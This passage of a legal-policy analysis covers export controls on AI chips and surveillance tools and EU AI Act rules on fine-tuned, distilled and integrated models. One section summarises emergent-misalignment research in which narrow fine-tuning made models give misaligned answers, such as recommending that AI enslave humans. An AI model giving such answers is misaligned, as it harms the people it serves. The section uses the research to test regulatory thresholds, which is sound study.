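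The government returned to performance figures for its most relaxed treatment of China. Since January 2026, BIS has considered applications case by case for chips with a total processing performance below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Nvidia's H200 falls below both limits, which apply regardless of a chip's design purpose. The applicant must also meet conditions on American supply, independent testing and the screening of remote users.

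### Cyber-surveillance items in the EU

The EU's Dual-Use Regulation (2021/821) has a list much like the American one, but also has a catch-all control for unlisted surveillance tools. When the European Commission (2016) proposed the reform, it argued that exports of such tools could affect human rights, so military strength was no longer the only concern.

The Regulation defines cyber-surveillance items as dual-use items "specially designed to enable the covert surveillance of natural persons" by monitoring, extracting, collecting or analysing data from information and telecommunication systems. Spyware that secretly copies messages from a phone is a clear example.

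Article 5 requires an exporter to obtain authorisation for an unlisted item of this kind if the authorities tell the exporter that the item is or may be intended for internal repression or serious violations of human rights or humanitarian law. An exporter that learns of such an intention through its own checks must notify the authorities, who then decide whether to require authorisation. Member states may extend the duty to exporters that have grounds for suspicion.

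The Regulation does not define "specially designed", so the Commission explained the term in non-binding guidelines in October 2024. Under the guidelines, covert surveillance must have been the main purpose of the product's development and design, but the product can have other uses. Spyware is therefore not exempt just because parents could also use it to find a lost phone.

The Commission's approach, like the 1975 explanation, focuses on purpose, but it avoids the weakness of requiring a sole purpose. The American definition catches almost any part for a listed product, then releases parts that meet one of a list of exceptions. An EU exporter considers the item's main purpose instead and has no list of releases to work through.

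The large transcription model would probably be outside Article 5 because its developer made it for ordinary transcription, even though a secret police force could use it to transcribe thousands of intercepted calls. Article 5 might apply if a company built the model into a product that secretly collects calls and searches them for political opponents. Face recognition is harder to classify. The Commission accepts that it has ordinary uses, such as checking identities, and does not treat all of it as cyber-surveillance.

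Article 5 does not apply even if the exporter of the transcription model knows that the secret police will use it for repression, because the model was not specially designed for covert surveillance. Other catch-all controls in the Regulation cover weapons of mass destruction and certain military uses, but a police force's transcription work might involve neither. The limitation protects sellers of ordinary software, but it leaves a significant gap in the Regulation's protection of human rights.

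### Why generality has a different effect in the AI Act

The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models mostly concern information, so a provider can usually sell its model once it has prepared the required documents. An export licence requirement is more restrictive, because the government can refuse the licence and stop the sale.

A government that required licences for every general-purpose motor would restrict much harmless trade to prevent a few military uses. Foreign customers could often buy a similar motor elsewhere, so the restriction might hurt domestic manufacturers without keeping motors from any army. A motor developed for one weapon is better suited to export controls because it has fewer civilian buyers and is harder to replace.

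Under export controls, if the joint's developer doesn't know what customers will build with it, that supports the claim that the joint has no special connection to a weapon. The AI Act instead treats uncertainty about a model's final use as a reason to impose duties on its provider.

General-purpose items can still be subject to export control, however. Entry 2B001 covers machine tools that meet certain precision limits, but excludes special-purpose machines limited to making items such as crankshafts, jewellery parts or dental prostheses. A machine that can combine turning, milling and grinding must be checked against the entry for each ability. The special-purpose machines are excluded because they cannot make weapon parts, as a precise and versatile machine can.

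Missile controls can also cover items that nobody designed or modified for the controlled purpose. Where an entry refers to items "usable in" or "capable of" a purpose, an item only has to be suitable for it. BIS gives the example that any memory circuit built to military specifications is capable of operating in a guidance system. The short-lived control on AI model weights likewise applied regardless of the developer's purpose.

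Generality helps a manufacturer when a rule depends on why an item was developed, but hurts when the rule depends on what the item can do. For parts, it usually helps, because the control lists use "specially designed" so often. But legislators who worry about a powerful capability have good reason to write rules based on what an item can do.

### The burden on exporters

General-purpose goods come off control lists more easily, so governments rely more on catch-all controls to stop dangerous sales of them. Exporters object that this makes them do the government's work. A company can compare its product with a technical entry on a list, but it has no intelligence service to find out whether a foreign distributor is a front for a missile programme.

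The November chip rule, for example, is hard to apply because a seller may need to know who rents computing power from the buyer's data centre, where those customers' parent companies are headquartered, and whether their share is "significant". A large chip company can employ people to investigate, but a small reseller may refuse every customer that looks risky, including honest ones.

Official estimates can understate this work. BIS expected its January policy on chips for China to add about 100 applications and 28.3 hours of paperwork a year, or about 17 minutes per application. But an applicant must certify American supply, arrange independent testing and list certain remote users. Seventeen minutes may cover filling in the form, but it can hardly cover the investigation the form requires.

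The case for catch-all controls is that no list can name every item that might help a weapons programme, and a company that knows the limits can design a product just below them, as Nvidia did with the H20. Exporters also have information that officials lack, because they have met the customer and seen the order. They can notice, for example, that a customer claiming to be a bakery wants radiation-hardened motors. Without catch-all controls, governments would probably write longer lists, which would burden even exporters with no suspicious customers.

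This reply is convincing when an exporter has clear knowledge or when the government, having already done most of the investigation, has informed it of a risk. It is much less convincing when a company must discover a hidden end use and judge whether an amount is "significant" without a definition. Governments can reduce that uncertainty by naming risky customers or setting numerical limits, though evaders can then work around both.

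The remaining burden of checking buyers will be heaviest for makers of general-purpose goods. A company that sells three munitions robots a year can investigate each buyer, but one that sells 10,000 joints through distributors cannot. Even if the joint maker spends months proving that its product is not specially designed, it still needs to know where the joints go.

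## Fine-tuning and other changes after release

An AI model is far easier to change after release than a robot joint, which its maker can expect to work in much the same way for years. Anyone who has the model's parameters can train it further, and the original developer may never find out. Legislators therefore have to decide when a change produces a new model and who is responsible for it.

Under Recital 97 of the EU AI Act, fine-tuning can turn a general-purpose AI model into a new one. But the Act does not specify when the company that did the fine-tuning counts as the new model's provider. Sun and colleagues add that the Act does not clearly define "AI model", which leaves doubt about whether its rules cover certain modified models.

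### The one-third rule

Under the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines on general-purpose models, a company that changes someone else's model (a "downstream modifier") becomes a provider only if the change significantly alters the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As an indicative test, the Commission assumes the change is this significant if the modifier uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original model.

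If the original model took 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, the threshold is 10^24 FLOP. A company that adds 4 × 10^23 FLOP (13%) does not become a provider, but one that adds 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP (40%) does.

Fine-tuning normally leaves the number of parameters unchanged, so that number cancels out when the Commission's formula is used to compare compute, and the test depends only on the amount of training data. To become the provider of a language model trained on 18 trillion tokens, a modifier would need to train it on more than 6 trillion additional tokens.

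The Commission chose a relative threshold because training a larger model on the same extra data takes more compute. According to the law firm Mason Hayes & Curran, the Commission's spring 2025 draft used a fixed threshold of around 3 × 10^21 FLOP, although Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) describes the draft's threshold as relative. Under the fixed threshold, a company would have become the provider of a 70-billion-parameter model after training it on only about 7 billion more tokens.

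The guidelines cite no experiments to explain why the line is at a third instead of a fifth or a half. The Commission expects such a large modification to change the model noticeably and use a lot of new data. It also argues that a provider cannot reasonably foresee how so much outside training will affect systemic risk.

A modifier that becomes a provider has to document only its own changes, and its copyright policy and training-data summary need to cover only the data it added. If the original model had systemic risk, the modified model does too, and the modifier takes on the extra duties that come with that status. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, modifiers become providers only "in exceptional circumstances".

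When a modification falls below the one-third threshold, the original provider implicitly remains responsible for compliance even though it did not make the change, according to Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025). The firm sees an exception when a licensee markets the modified model under its own name or trademark. That exception could apply to many of the cases the rule covers, since companies usually sell fine-tuned models under their own names. The Commission's FAQ suggests there is no such exception, because it ties provider status specifically to the one-third test.

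### When the original figure is unknown

Many developers keep their training compute secret. If a modifier cannot reasonably know or estimate the figure, the Commission replaces it with one of the Act's general thresholds. The line is then a third of 10^25 FLOP for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 FLOP for any other general-purpose model.

The table applies both methods to the same four modifications.

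| Original model | Added compute | A third of the original | Provider if the original figure is known? | Fallback line | Provider if it is unknown? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 10^23 FLOP | 5 × 10^22 | 6.7 × 10^22 | No | 3.3 × 10^22 | Yes |
| 6 × 10^24 FLOP | 10^23 | 2 × 10^24 | No | 3.3 × 10^22 | Yes |
| 3 × 10^26 FLOP, systemic risk | 5 × 10^24 | 10^26 | No | 3.3 × 10^24 | Yes |
| 3 × 10^22 FLOP, general-purpose by exception | 2 × 10^22 | 10^22 | Yes | 3.3 × 10^22 | No |

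The fallback is usually stricter than the real line, because almost every general-purpose model took more compute to train than the threshold on which its fallback is based. In the second row, the fallback is 60 times lower than the real line, and for a model just below 10^25 FLOP it would be nearly 100 times lower. The fallback is higher than the real line only for an unusually small model, like the one in the last row.

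This lets the original developer legally turn a customer into a provider by withholding the model's training compute, and reverse that by disclosing the figure. Modifiers therefore have good reason to estimate it, and the Commission accepts an estimate that is accurate to within 30%. Estimating is feasible for an open model whose developer has published its size and the amount of training data, but much harder for a closed model.

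Raising the systemic-risk threshold would also have an odd effect on the fallback. Experts and EU governments have urged the Commission to update the 10^25 figure, but by April 2026 it had not committed to doing so, according to Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*. If the Commission raised the figure to 10^26, a model trained with 5 × 10^25 FLOP could lose its systemic-risk status. The fallback line for that model's modifiers would then drop from 3.3 × 10^24 to 3.3 × 10^22. Regulating the original model less strictly would therefore make its modifiers count as providers at a hundredth of the compute, although their duties would be lighter.

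### Cheap fine-tuning with wide effects

The one-third test works only if a small amount of training changes a model only slightly. The clearest evidence against this assumption comes from research on emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow task makes it behave badly in unrelated ways.

In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for code and the assistant supplies code with a security flaw without disclosing it. On eight selected questions unrelated to code, about 20% of the fine-tuned model's answers were misaligned, such as recommending that AI enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to these questions.

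In a control experiment, the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class, and the fine-tuned model did not become misaligned. This suggests that the code itself was not the cause. The effect was much weaker in an open model with 32 billion parameters, at about 5%. A version of the study appeared in *Nature* in January 2026.

In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Turner, Soligo and colleagues trained models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous advice about extreme sports, and the models then gave misaligned answers up to 40% of the time. The effect appeared even in a model with half a billion parameters. In one experiment they trained only a very small set of added parameters and left the model's own unchanged. OpenAI researchers reported in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) that fine-tuning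 a misaligned model on a few hundred harmless examples restored good behaviour.

If 6,000 examples average 500 tokens each, they contain 3 million tokens. For a model trained on 18 trillion tokens, that is about one six-millionth of the original training, so a modifier would have to repeat the fine-tuning about two million times to reach a third of the original.

The Commission's general standard might still cover such a modifier, because it includes significant changes in systemic risk and the compute test is only indicative. But a company that relies on the compute test would have no reason to check the general standard. The original provider would not know about the change, although on Orrick's reading it would remain responsible.

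Compute is a better guide to capability than to harm. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), from the coding company Cursor, describes an experiment on a small Qwen model. Cursor trained the model further on code at three levels of compute, then gave each version the same reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward). The versions that had become better at predicting code also earned higher rewards afterwards. The one-third test should therefore be more reliable at detecting a company that makes a model much more capable through ordinary training than one that makes a model harmful.

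Some changes need no training. Quantisation stores a model's parameters with less numerical precision, and pruning removes some of them. Both can alter what a model does, usually for the worse, but add little or nothing to the compute that the Commission counts.

### Several modifiers in a row

Suppose four companies modify a model in turn, each starting from the previous company's version. The original model took 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and each company adds 9 × 10^23, or 30% of that. Together they add 120% of the original compute, but no single company adds more than a third of it.

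The guidelines don't specify whether the "original model" for the fourth company is the first developer's model or the third company's version. Under the second, more lenient reading, the four companies' shares would be 30%, 23%, 19% and 16%, because each company starts from a model with more training than the last. The first developer would apparently remain responsible for the final model, even though the four other companies together did more of its training.

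Two companies' combined training can also push a model past the systemic-risk threshold. If the developer used 9 × 10^24 FLOP and a modifier adds 2 × 10^24, the total is 1.1 × 10^25. The modifier has added only 22% to the original compute, so it isn't a provider under the indicative test, and the developer never trained a model above the threshold. The Commission could apply its broader standard and treat the modifier as responsible for the change in risk, but the guidelines don't cover this case.

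A single company can raise the same problem by making many small changes. Cursor's *Composer* page describes learning from users' interactions and releasing an improved version of the model several times a day. Each update would be tiny if the Commission assessed it separately. The sensible approach is to add up all the changes a company has made to the same base model, since otherwise it could avoid the rule by splitting its training into pieces.

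### Composer 2 and training for one field

Cursor's coding model Composer 2 appears to be far past the one-third mark. It is based on Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, according to Composer 2's technical report. Cursor continued the pre-training on mostly code, then used reinforcement learning on a large set of programming tasks. Lee Robinson, a Cursor vice president, said Kimi accounted for roughly a quarter of the total compute, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026).

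On that figure, Cursor used three times as much compute as Moonshot, or nine times the threshold. Its later model, Composer 2.5, starts from the same Kimi checkpoint, and Cursor attributes 85% of the total compute to its own training. That is 5.7 times as much as Moonshot used, or 17 times the threshold. With the extra training, Composer 2.5 scored 63.2% on a set of hard tasks from Cursor's own benchmark, compared with 52.2% for Composer 2.

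Cursor supplied these proportions itself and has not explained how it calculated them. The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) reports Robinson's remark as a quarter of the "pretraining", which is a narrower measure. For models without systemic risk, the Commission counts only compute that directly contributes to updating the parameters. In reinforcement learning, a model generates attempts at a task and then learns from them, and it is debatable whether generating the attempts counts. But generation takes about two operations per parameter for each token and learning takes about six, so leaving out generation should not change the result. On Robinson's figure, Composer 2 would fall to the threshold only if eight-ninths of Cursor's compute did not count.

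Cursor would then be a provider under the EU rules if it offers Composer in the EU and Composer is still a general-purpose model. The second condition is less certain, but Composer 2 probably meets it. It also answers questions, writes plans, searches the web and follows instructions in ordinary language, and the Commission accepts that a model specialised in one field can still be general-purpose. Co-founder Aman Sanger said that Cursor had trained the model only on code and that "It won't help you do your taxes," but training on code doesn't necessarily erase what Kimi could do before. Testing Composer 2 on non-coding tasks would give better evidence than Sanger's remark.

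If it is, Cursor would have to publish a summary of the data it added. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* lists the additional training data for Composer 2.5 as undisclosed. Cursor also did not mention Kimi when it launched Composer 2, and admitted using the model only after others had found traces of it. Moonshot then confirmed, in a statement reproduced by Willison (2026), that Cursor had used Kimi through a commercial partnership with the hosting company Fireworks.

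Composer 2 may even have passed the systemic-risk threshold of 10^25 FLOP, because a provider must count the compute behind any existing parameters it starts from. If Kimi's training accounts for a quarter of the total, the total exceeds 10^25 once that training exceeds 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP. Kimi has 1.04 trillion parameters but uses only 32 billion for each token. By the Commission's formula, applied roughly to those 32 billion, Kimi would reach that amount after about 13 trillion tokens. Developers used more tokens than that for several much smaller models on the Commission's reference list.

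In a more extreme case, a company could take the downloadable language model, trained with 3 × 10^24 FLOP, and add 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP of speech training until it can only transcribe. The company has passed the one-third mark, and losing nearly all its abilities is a significant change in the model's generality. But the result is no longer a general-purpose model, so the company has none of the duties that come with one. The indicative test gives the wrong answer here, and the company would have to show that the old abilities are gone. That is harder than for a model trained only on transcription, because a clever prompt may still bring back some of the old abilities.

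### Distillation into a new model

In distillation, a small "student" model learns to imitate a larger "teacher". Suppose a company trains a new student with 3 billion parameters on 2 trillion tokens, using a teacher that was trained with 2 × 10^25 FLOP. The student's training takes 3.6 × 10^22 FLOP, which is 0.2% of the teacher's compute and below the 10^23 threshold for a general-purpose model.

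The student would therefore not meet the indicative tests, whether the Commission regarded it as a modified teacher or as a new model. Calling it new seems more natural, since none of its parameters come from the teacher. The student may still be general-purpose under the exception, but the company has to recognise this without relying on the compute figure.

The result changes if the student starts from an existing small model, because the one-third test would then compare the new training with that model's original training. If its developer had trained it on 18 trillion tokens, 2 trillion more would be 11%, so the company would not become a provider.

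Whether a distilled model counts as a new model can also depend on who distilled it. The Commission regards a provider's later development of its own model as part of that model's lifecycle, and it mentions distillation among the techniques that make models hard to separate. A student model made by the teacher's developer might therefore count as the same model as the teacher, while an identical student made by someone else would not.

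### Later training in American rules

Under California's SB 53, a foundation model becomes a frontier model at 10^26 operations, counting the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. A model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations therefore becomes a frontier model if its developer later fine-tunes it with another 2 × 10^25. The developer must also publish a new report when it releases a "substantially modified version" of a frontier model, though the law does not define how much modification is substantial.

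The result is less clear if another company does the later training. The law defines a frontier developer as someone who has used, or intends to use, enough compute to meet the threshold. On the most natural reading, a company that added only 2 × 10^25 operations would not qualify, even though the finished model is above the threshold. The original developer stopped below it, so a model could count as a frontier model in California even though neither company counts as a frontier developer. For the same reason, the law does not cover someone who uses little compute to fine-tune another company's frontier model, however much the model's behaviour changes.

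The abandoned federal Diffusion Rule applied the same figure to exports of unpublished weights. Whoever exported the weights needed the licence, so officials did not have to decide whether a fine-tuner had become a new developer. Later training presumably counted towards the total, in which case the exporter of the 1.1 × 10^26 model would have needed a licence no matter which company had done each part of the training.

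When several parties modify the same model, a running total of training compute works better than the EU's one-third test, because small additions can eventually add up to the threshold. But it works only if the law also makes somebody responsible for the total. It also treats modifications very unevenly, since a tiny addition can push a model over the threshold if it was already close, while a huge addition to a smaller model may not.

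### Substantial modification of finished products

EU product law has a different test for changes to high-risk AI systems and machines. Article 3(23) of the AI Act defines a "substantial modification" as a change to an AI system after its release that the provider did not foresee or plan in the original conformity assessment. The change must also either affect the system's compliance with the Act's requirements for high-risk systems or alter the intended purpose for which the provider assessed it. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), by the Brussels think tank CERRE, also treats these two effects separately.

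An employer might fine-tune a program that ranks job applicants and make it much less accurate for older candidates. Because accuracy is one of the Act's requirements, this may be a substantial modification even if the training took only a few minutes. The change would not count as one if the provider had planned regular retraining, set limits on the changes and covered them in the original assessment. Recital 128 gives a new operating system or software architecture as an example of a change that may require a new assessment.

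The Machinery Regulation defines a substantial modification mainly by physical danger. It is a physical or digital change that the manufacturer did not foresee or plan and that creates a new hazard or increases an existing risk. The change must also require either added guards or protective devices that involve changing the safety control system, or extra measures for stability or mechanical strength. Whoever makes such a change takes on the manufacturer's obligations, except for non-professional users who modify their own machines for their own use.

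New software for the pallet-moving humanoid may or may not count as a substantial modification. If a warehouse teaches it to lift heavy boxes above its head, and the robot then needs extra measures to stop it toppling over, the warehouse probably becomes its manufacturer. Teaching it to count stock and water the plants makes it more general, but this is a substantial modification only if the new tasks create dangers that need further protection.

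Both tests would deal with harmful fine-tuning that uses little compute better than a compute threshold, because they depend on the change's effects. They would also avoid burdening a modifier who uses a lot of compute without creating new danger. But they need something fixed to compare the change with, such as an intended purpose or an original safety assessment. Pacchiardi and colleagues point out that the AI Act's definition does not carry over directly to general-purpose models, which have no intended purpose. They also doubt that developers will soon be able to predict how much a given amount of fine-tuning could change a model's behaviour, so a provider could hardly assess every future modification in advance.

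### Measuring the change in behaviour

Pacchiardi and colleagues propose comparing the model before and after the change. Their study appears in a Joint Research Centre collection that, according to the European Commission (2025), informed the guidelines.

Their preferred method uses the four areas of cognitive ability that Burden and colleagues proposed for measuring generality. An evaluator scores the original and modified versions in each area and adds up the absolute differences. If the total exceeds a set threshold, the modified version counts as a new model.

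Suppose a model scores 4, 4, 3 and 3. One company raises the last score to 4, and another raises the second to 5. Each has changed the model by 1, and the final version is 2 away from the original. Small changes in the same direction add up, which addresses the problem of several modifiers. If the second company instead lowered the last score back to 3, the distance would correctly be zero. A test based only on the largest single difference would still give 1 after both improvements, so it would not capture this accumulation.

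The other method compares answers to individual multiple-choice questions. Its measure, CAPA, corrects for the agreement one would expect by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement)

Suppose both versions answer 80% of four-option questions correctly. If their answers were independent, they would both be right on 64% of the questions and choose the same wrong answer on about 1.3%, so the expected agreement is 65.3%. If they actually agree on 90%, κ is (0.90 − 0.653) ÷ (1 − 0.653), or about 0.71. A κ of 1 means complete agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. The full measure also uses the probability each model gives to every option.

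The two methods can give different results. A model may get the same number of questions right after fine-tuning but make different mistakes, which changes its answers without changing its capability scores. Pacchiardi and colleagues think capability scores suit general-purpose models better because the scores reflect broad changes and depend less on which questions the evaluator chooses.

| Change | One-third test | Capability scores | Individual answers |
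|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap fine-tuning that makes a model misaligned | Far below the line | Probably little change | Depends on whether the questions concern values or conduct |
| Four modifiers adding 30% each | Each below the line | Changes in the same direction add up | Shows the difference from the original |
| Heavy training that leaves only transcription | Above the line | Large change | Large change |
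| Distillation into a small new model | Below the line if compared with the teacher | Depends on how well the student learned | Depends on how closely it imitates the teacher |

The first row shows the main weakness of the preferred method. A misaligned model may be just as capable as before but more inclined to give harmful answers. Pacchiardi and colleagues recognise this and suggest adding a separate profile for a model's inclinations, but they leave that to future work. Without it, the method would miss the change, as the one-third test does.

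They don't set a threshold, because they consider that a policy choice that needs data on how many modified models each value would cover. Extensive testing would also be expensive for a small company that fine-tunes a model for one customer. They therefore suggest experiments to find which simpler measures, such as the compute or data used in fine-tuning, predict changes in behaviour. If those experiments found a reliable link, regulators could keep a compute test for most modifiers and require behavioural tests only for doubtful cases. The emergent misalignment results suggest that any such measure would have to account for the content of the training data.

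### Making the original developer prepare for changes

*On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) argues that developers who modify existing models are hard to supervise because they are numerous, varied and reliant on the original developer for information. Regulating them directly could therefore be hard to enforce and could discourage useful work. But regulating only the original developers may fail if others can remove a model's safeguards or add dangerous abilities.

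They expect that governments will need to make original developers reduce the risks of later modification. One option is to require developers to test, before release, whether others could make a model more dangerous by modifying it. Another is to require developers to restrict modifications, for example by blocking fine-tuning above a set amount of compute or refusing access to customers who have broken the rules before. Where modifiers could still raise the risk to an unacceptable level, they would also place duties on the modifiers directly. They also discuss voluntary guidance and clearer liability law.

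Testing before release works well for cheap fine-tuning, because the developer can run many small fine-tuning experiments itself. A cap on fine-tuning compute is less convincing, because the emergent misalignment experiments would fit under almost any cap that still let customers do useful work. Instead of capping compute, a company that fine-tunes models on its own servers could inspect the training data and test the resulting model.

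None of these restrictions works once a developer has published the weights. The developer of the downloadable language model cannot cap anyone's compute or withdraw access from a dishonest user. It can only test beforehand how easily others could make the model dangerous, and keep the weights private if they could do it too easily. After publication, the original developer can no longer control what modifiers do, so direct duties on modifiers matter more for open models than for models that stay on the developer's servers.

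## Building a specific product from general-purpose parts

A company can give a general-purpose model a specific job by building it into a product, without retraining it. For example, a robot that unloads boxes from pallets in a warehouse might have a wheeled body and two arms from one firm and grippers from another. An American company sells the control model, which it made by fine-tuning another developer's general-purpose language model. A German integrator assembles the parts, writes software to connect the robot to the warehouse's order system, and sells the finished robot under its own name.

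Only the integrator made something specifically for unloading pallets. The table shows each company's main duties under EU law.

| Company | What it supplies | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Body maker | Body and arms without grippers | Declaration of incorporation and assembly instructions, if the body is partly completed machinery |
| Gripper maker | Grippers | Mostly what its contract requires |
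| Language-model developer | General-purpose AI model | Documentation, copyright policy and training-data summary |
| Control-model company | Fine-tuned model that outputs movements | Mostly what its contract requires |
| Integrator | Finished robot | The manufacturer's duties under machinery law, including future AI requirements |
| Warehouse | Nothing | Safe use, and further duties if it changes the robot or its purpose |

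### Documentation for the language model

A language model's developer keeps its duties after someone builds the model into a robot. Under its July 2025 guidelines on general-purpose models, the European Commission treats the developer as the provider of the model, while the company that builds the model into a system may be the provider of that system. The developer must keep its documentation, including the part written for companies that build on the model, up to date for as long as the model is in use.

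The Commission treats later versions of a developer's model as the same model, which could leave the integrator without the documentation it needs for the version it installed. If the developer improves the model every few months and revises a single document each time, that document will soon describe a different version from the one in the robot. The integrator should ask in its contract for documentation of the installed version.

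A bigger problem is that the documentation covers the language model, but the integrator installs the control model. The company that made the control model used far less than a third of the original training compute, so it doesn't count as the provider of a general-purpose model and doesn't have to give the integrator any documentation under those rules. The integrator can find out how well the language model translates, but the rules give it no right to know how often the control model drops a box.

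The result might differ if the control-model company fine-tuned the model through the developer's online service and never held the weights. According to the Commission, control over the weights may be an important factor in deciding who modified a model. If the developer counts as the modifier, the control model is arguably part of the lifecycle of the developer's original model, and the developer's documentation would have to cover it.

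An integrator gets even less information with a free and open-source language model, since the model's developer can be exempt from the documentation duty. The developer loses this exemption if it charges for the model. The Commission gives the example of a licence that is free for academics but requires payment for commercial use. A developer that charges robot companies under such a licence must therefore provide the documentation.

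### Excluding the EU market

Selling only in the United States would not free the language model's developer from these duties, because its American customer sells to a German integrator. The guidelines treat a model as placed on the EU market once someone sells a system containing it there, and they normally treat the original developer as the model's provider.

The developer can avoid this result by excluding "in a clear and unequivocal way" the distribution and use of the model in the EU, including its integration into systems meant for sale there. If a company then builds the model into a system and sells the system in the EU anyway, that company becomes the provider of the model.

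The guidelines describe a chain of two companies, but the warehouse robot involves three, with the control-model company in the middle. Read literally, the guidelines make the integrator the model's provider, since it builds the system and sells it in the EU. It would be fairer to make the control-model company responsible, because it brought the model into the EU by selling it to the integrator and may be the only one of the two that saw the exclusion.

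Whoever becomes the provider must document how someone else trained the model, which may be impossible without the developer's help. The open-source exemption would probably not apply, because a licence that excludes the EU does not let everyone use the model freely. An integrator should therefore check the licence of every model in its product, including models its suppliers built on.

### A high-risk purpose for a general system

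Suppose the integrator also supplies a chat assistant, built on the same language model, that answers supervisors' questions about stock and deliveries. The warehouse's managers start using it to rank workers by speed and decide whose contracts to renew. Evaluating workers this way is high-risk under the AI Act, although answering questions about stock is not.

Article 25 of the Act determines who is responsible after such a change. As the European Commission's *Article 25* page sets out, a company becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it does any of the following:

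- puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market, although a contract can allocate the duties differently;
- substantially modifies a high-risk system that remains high-risk; or
- changes the purpose of a system that was not high-risk, including a general-purpose one, so that it becomes high-risk.

The third case covers the warehouse even if it hasn't changed any code. The integrator is then no longer the provider of that system, but it must cooperate with the warehouse by supplying technical documentation, describing known limitations and ways the system can fail, and giving targeted access for testing. It can still protect its trade secrets.

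The integrator has no duty to cooperate if it clearly specified that nobody may turn the assistant into a high-risk system. This exception is oddly drafted, because it cancels the whole paragraph, including the sentence that relieves the first provider of responsibility. Read literally, it might mean that a company that forbids high-risk uses remains a provider when a customer ignores the ban. The legislators more likely meant to remove only the duty to cooperate, since that is the only effect the exception mentions.

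If the integrator advertised the assistant for any office task, a prohibition in the terms of service may not protect it. Under the European Commission's draft interpretation of intended purpose, the integrator would have been the provider of a high-risk system from the start. CERRE notes that the intended purpose can be harder to identify for general-purpose and agentic systems (which carry out tasks in several steps). The two companies could therefore easily disagree about which of them set the high-risk purpose.

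Article 25 also requires a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk system and any company that supplies a model, tool or component for it. The agreement must set out the information, technical access and other help the provider needs. Companies that publish free and open-source tools are exempt, but the exemption does not cover general-purpose AI models. The developer of a downloadable language model would therefore seem to need an agreement with every high-risk provider that uses the model, even if the developer does not know who those providers are. Standard terms attached to the download might be enough.

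The European Parliament and Council introduced fines for breaching the cooperation and agreement duties in a July 2026 amendment. The Commission wrote in its May draft that it was preparing separate guidelines on Article 25, which could clarify who must sign which agreements.

### The control model inside machinery

Article 25 would have helped the integrator most with the robot's control model, but the July amendment removed AI in machinery from the article's scope. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, from the German occupational safety and standards body KAN, says the machinery change came at short notice and long remained contentious.

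The integrator first has to work out whether the control model is a safety component. Under a new paragraph, AI qualifies if its failure would endanger health and safety, even if it performs a task like moving boxes, which seems to fall under the July amendment's exclusion for automation. The control model meets this test if its failure could swing a 20-kilogram box into a worker, whatever purpose its maker wrote in the manual. The model is then high-risk if the robot also needs a third-party conformity assessment.

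The Machinery Regulation's own definition of a safety component excludes parts that a machine needs to function. The robot cannot move without its control model, so the model is probably not a safety component under that law. Arthur Cox's *EU AI Act Commission Draft Guidelines High Risk AI Systems* explains that only the AI Act's definition matters for classification under the Act. The control-model company can therefore supply a high-risk safety component without having a manufacturer's duties under machinery law.

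Only the amended Act's classification rule, a provision on real-world testing and some final provisions now apply to high-risk AI in machinery. Secondary legislation will add the other requirements to the Machinery Regulation and must apply by 2 August 2028. It must reflect the Act's design requirements, such as those on risk management, data and human oversight, as well as its articles on quality management, record-keeping, monitoring after sale and reporting serious incidents.

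Article 25 is on neither list. The integrator will have to show that the robot meets requirements for accuracy and data quality, but the Act will not oblige the control-model company to provide the information needed to show this. The Commission must ensure a level of protection consistent with the Act, so it might try to fill this gap. But its power is to add health and safety requirements for machinery, and a duty on a software supplier to share test results would fit awkwardly among them.

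Different rules would apply if the same companies built a hospital robot that lifts patients and counts as a regulated medical device, because medical devices are still under the Act's full high-risk rules. If the robot's AI is a high-risk safety component sold under the manufacturer's name, the manufacturer is its provider, and the control-model company must sign an agreement to help. This gives the manufacturer a legal right to help that the warehouse robot's manufacturer lacks, even if the two robots use identical control models. The Commission can still limit these duties where medical-device law protects people equally well.

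The legislators made the change to stop two overlapping laws from applying to the same machine. They also let manufacturers rely on technical standards written for the AI Act until machinery has its own. Neither measure gives the integrator the information it needs from its supplier.

### One company for everything

A large company might make the language model, the control model and the robot. It would still have the duties for general-purpose models if it kept the language model in-house, because selling the robot in the EU also places the model on the market.

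The July amendment made the AI Office the only supervisor of most systems built on a model from the same corporate group, so a company cannot change its supervisor by moving its chatbot to a subsidiary. Under the European Commission's *Article 75* text, the provider must report serious incidents to the AI Office, which is also responsible for any third-party assessment the system needs before sale.

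National authorities supervise the robot, while the AI Office supervises the language model inside it, so they need to share information. Under Article 75, if a national authority cannot finish investigating a high-risk system because it lacks information about the general-purpose model, it can ask the AI Office, which must supply the relevant information within 30 days. But Article 75 is not among the provisions that still apply to high-risk AI in machinery. After an accident with the warehouse robot, inspectors may therefore have to rely on voluntary cooperation or on whatever powers machinery law gives them.

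### Controlled American parts in a foreign robot

American export law can follow a part into a finished foreign product. A robot built in Germany normally falls outside it, but the US Export Administration Regulations apply if the robot contains too much controlled American content. The basic calculation is:

share = value of controlled American content ÷ value of the finished product

The rules apply if the share of controlled content exceeds 25% for most destinations, or 10% for a few, such as North Korea and Cuba. "Controlled" content means American parts or software that would themselves need a licence to be sent to the same destination.

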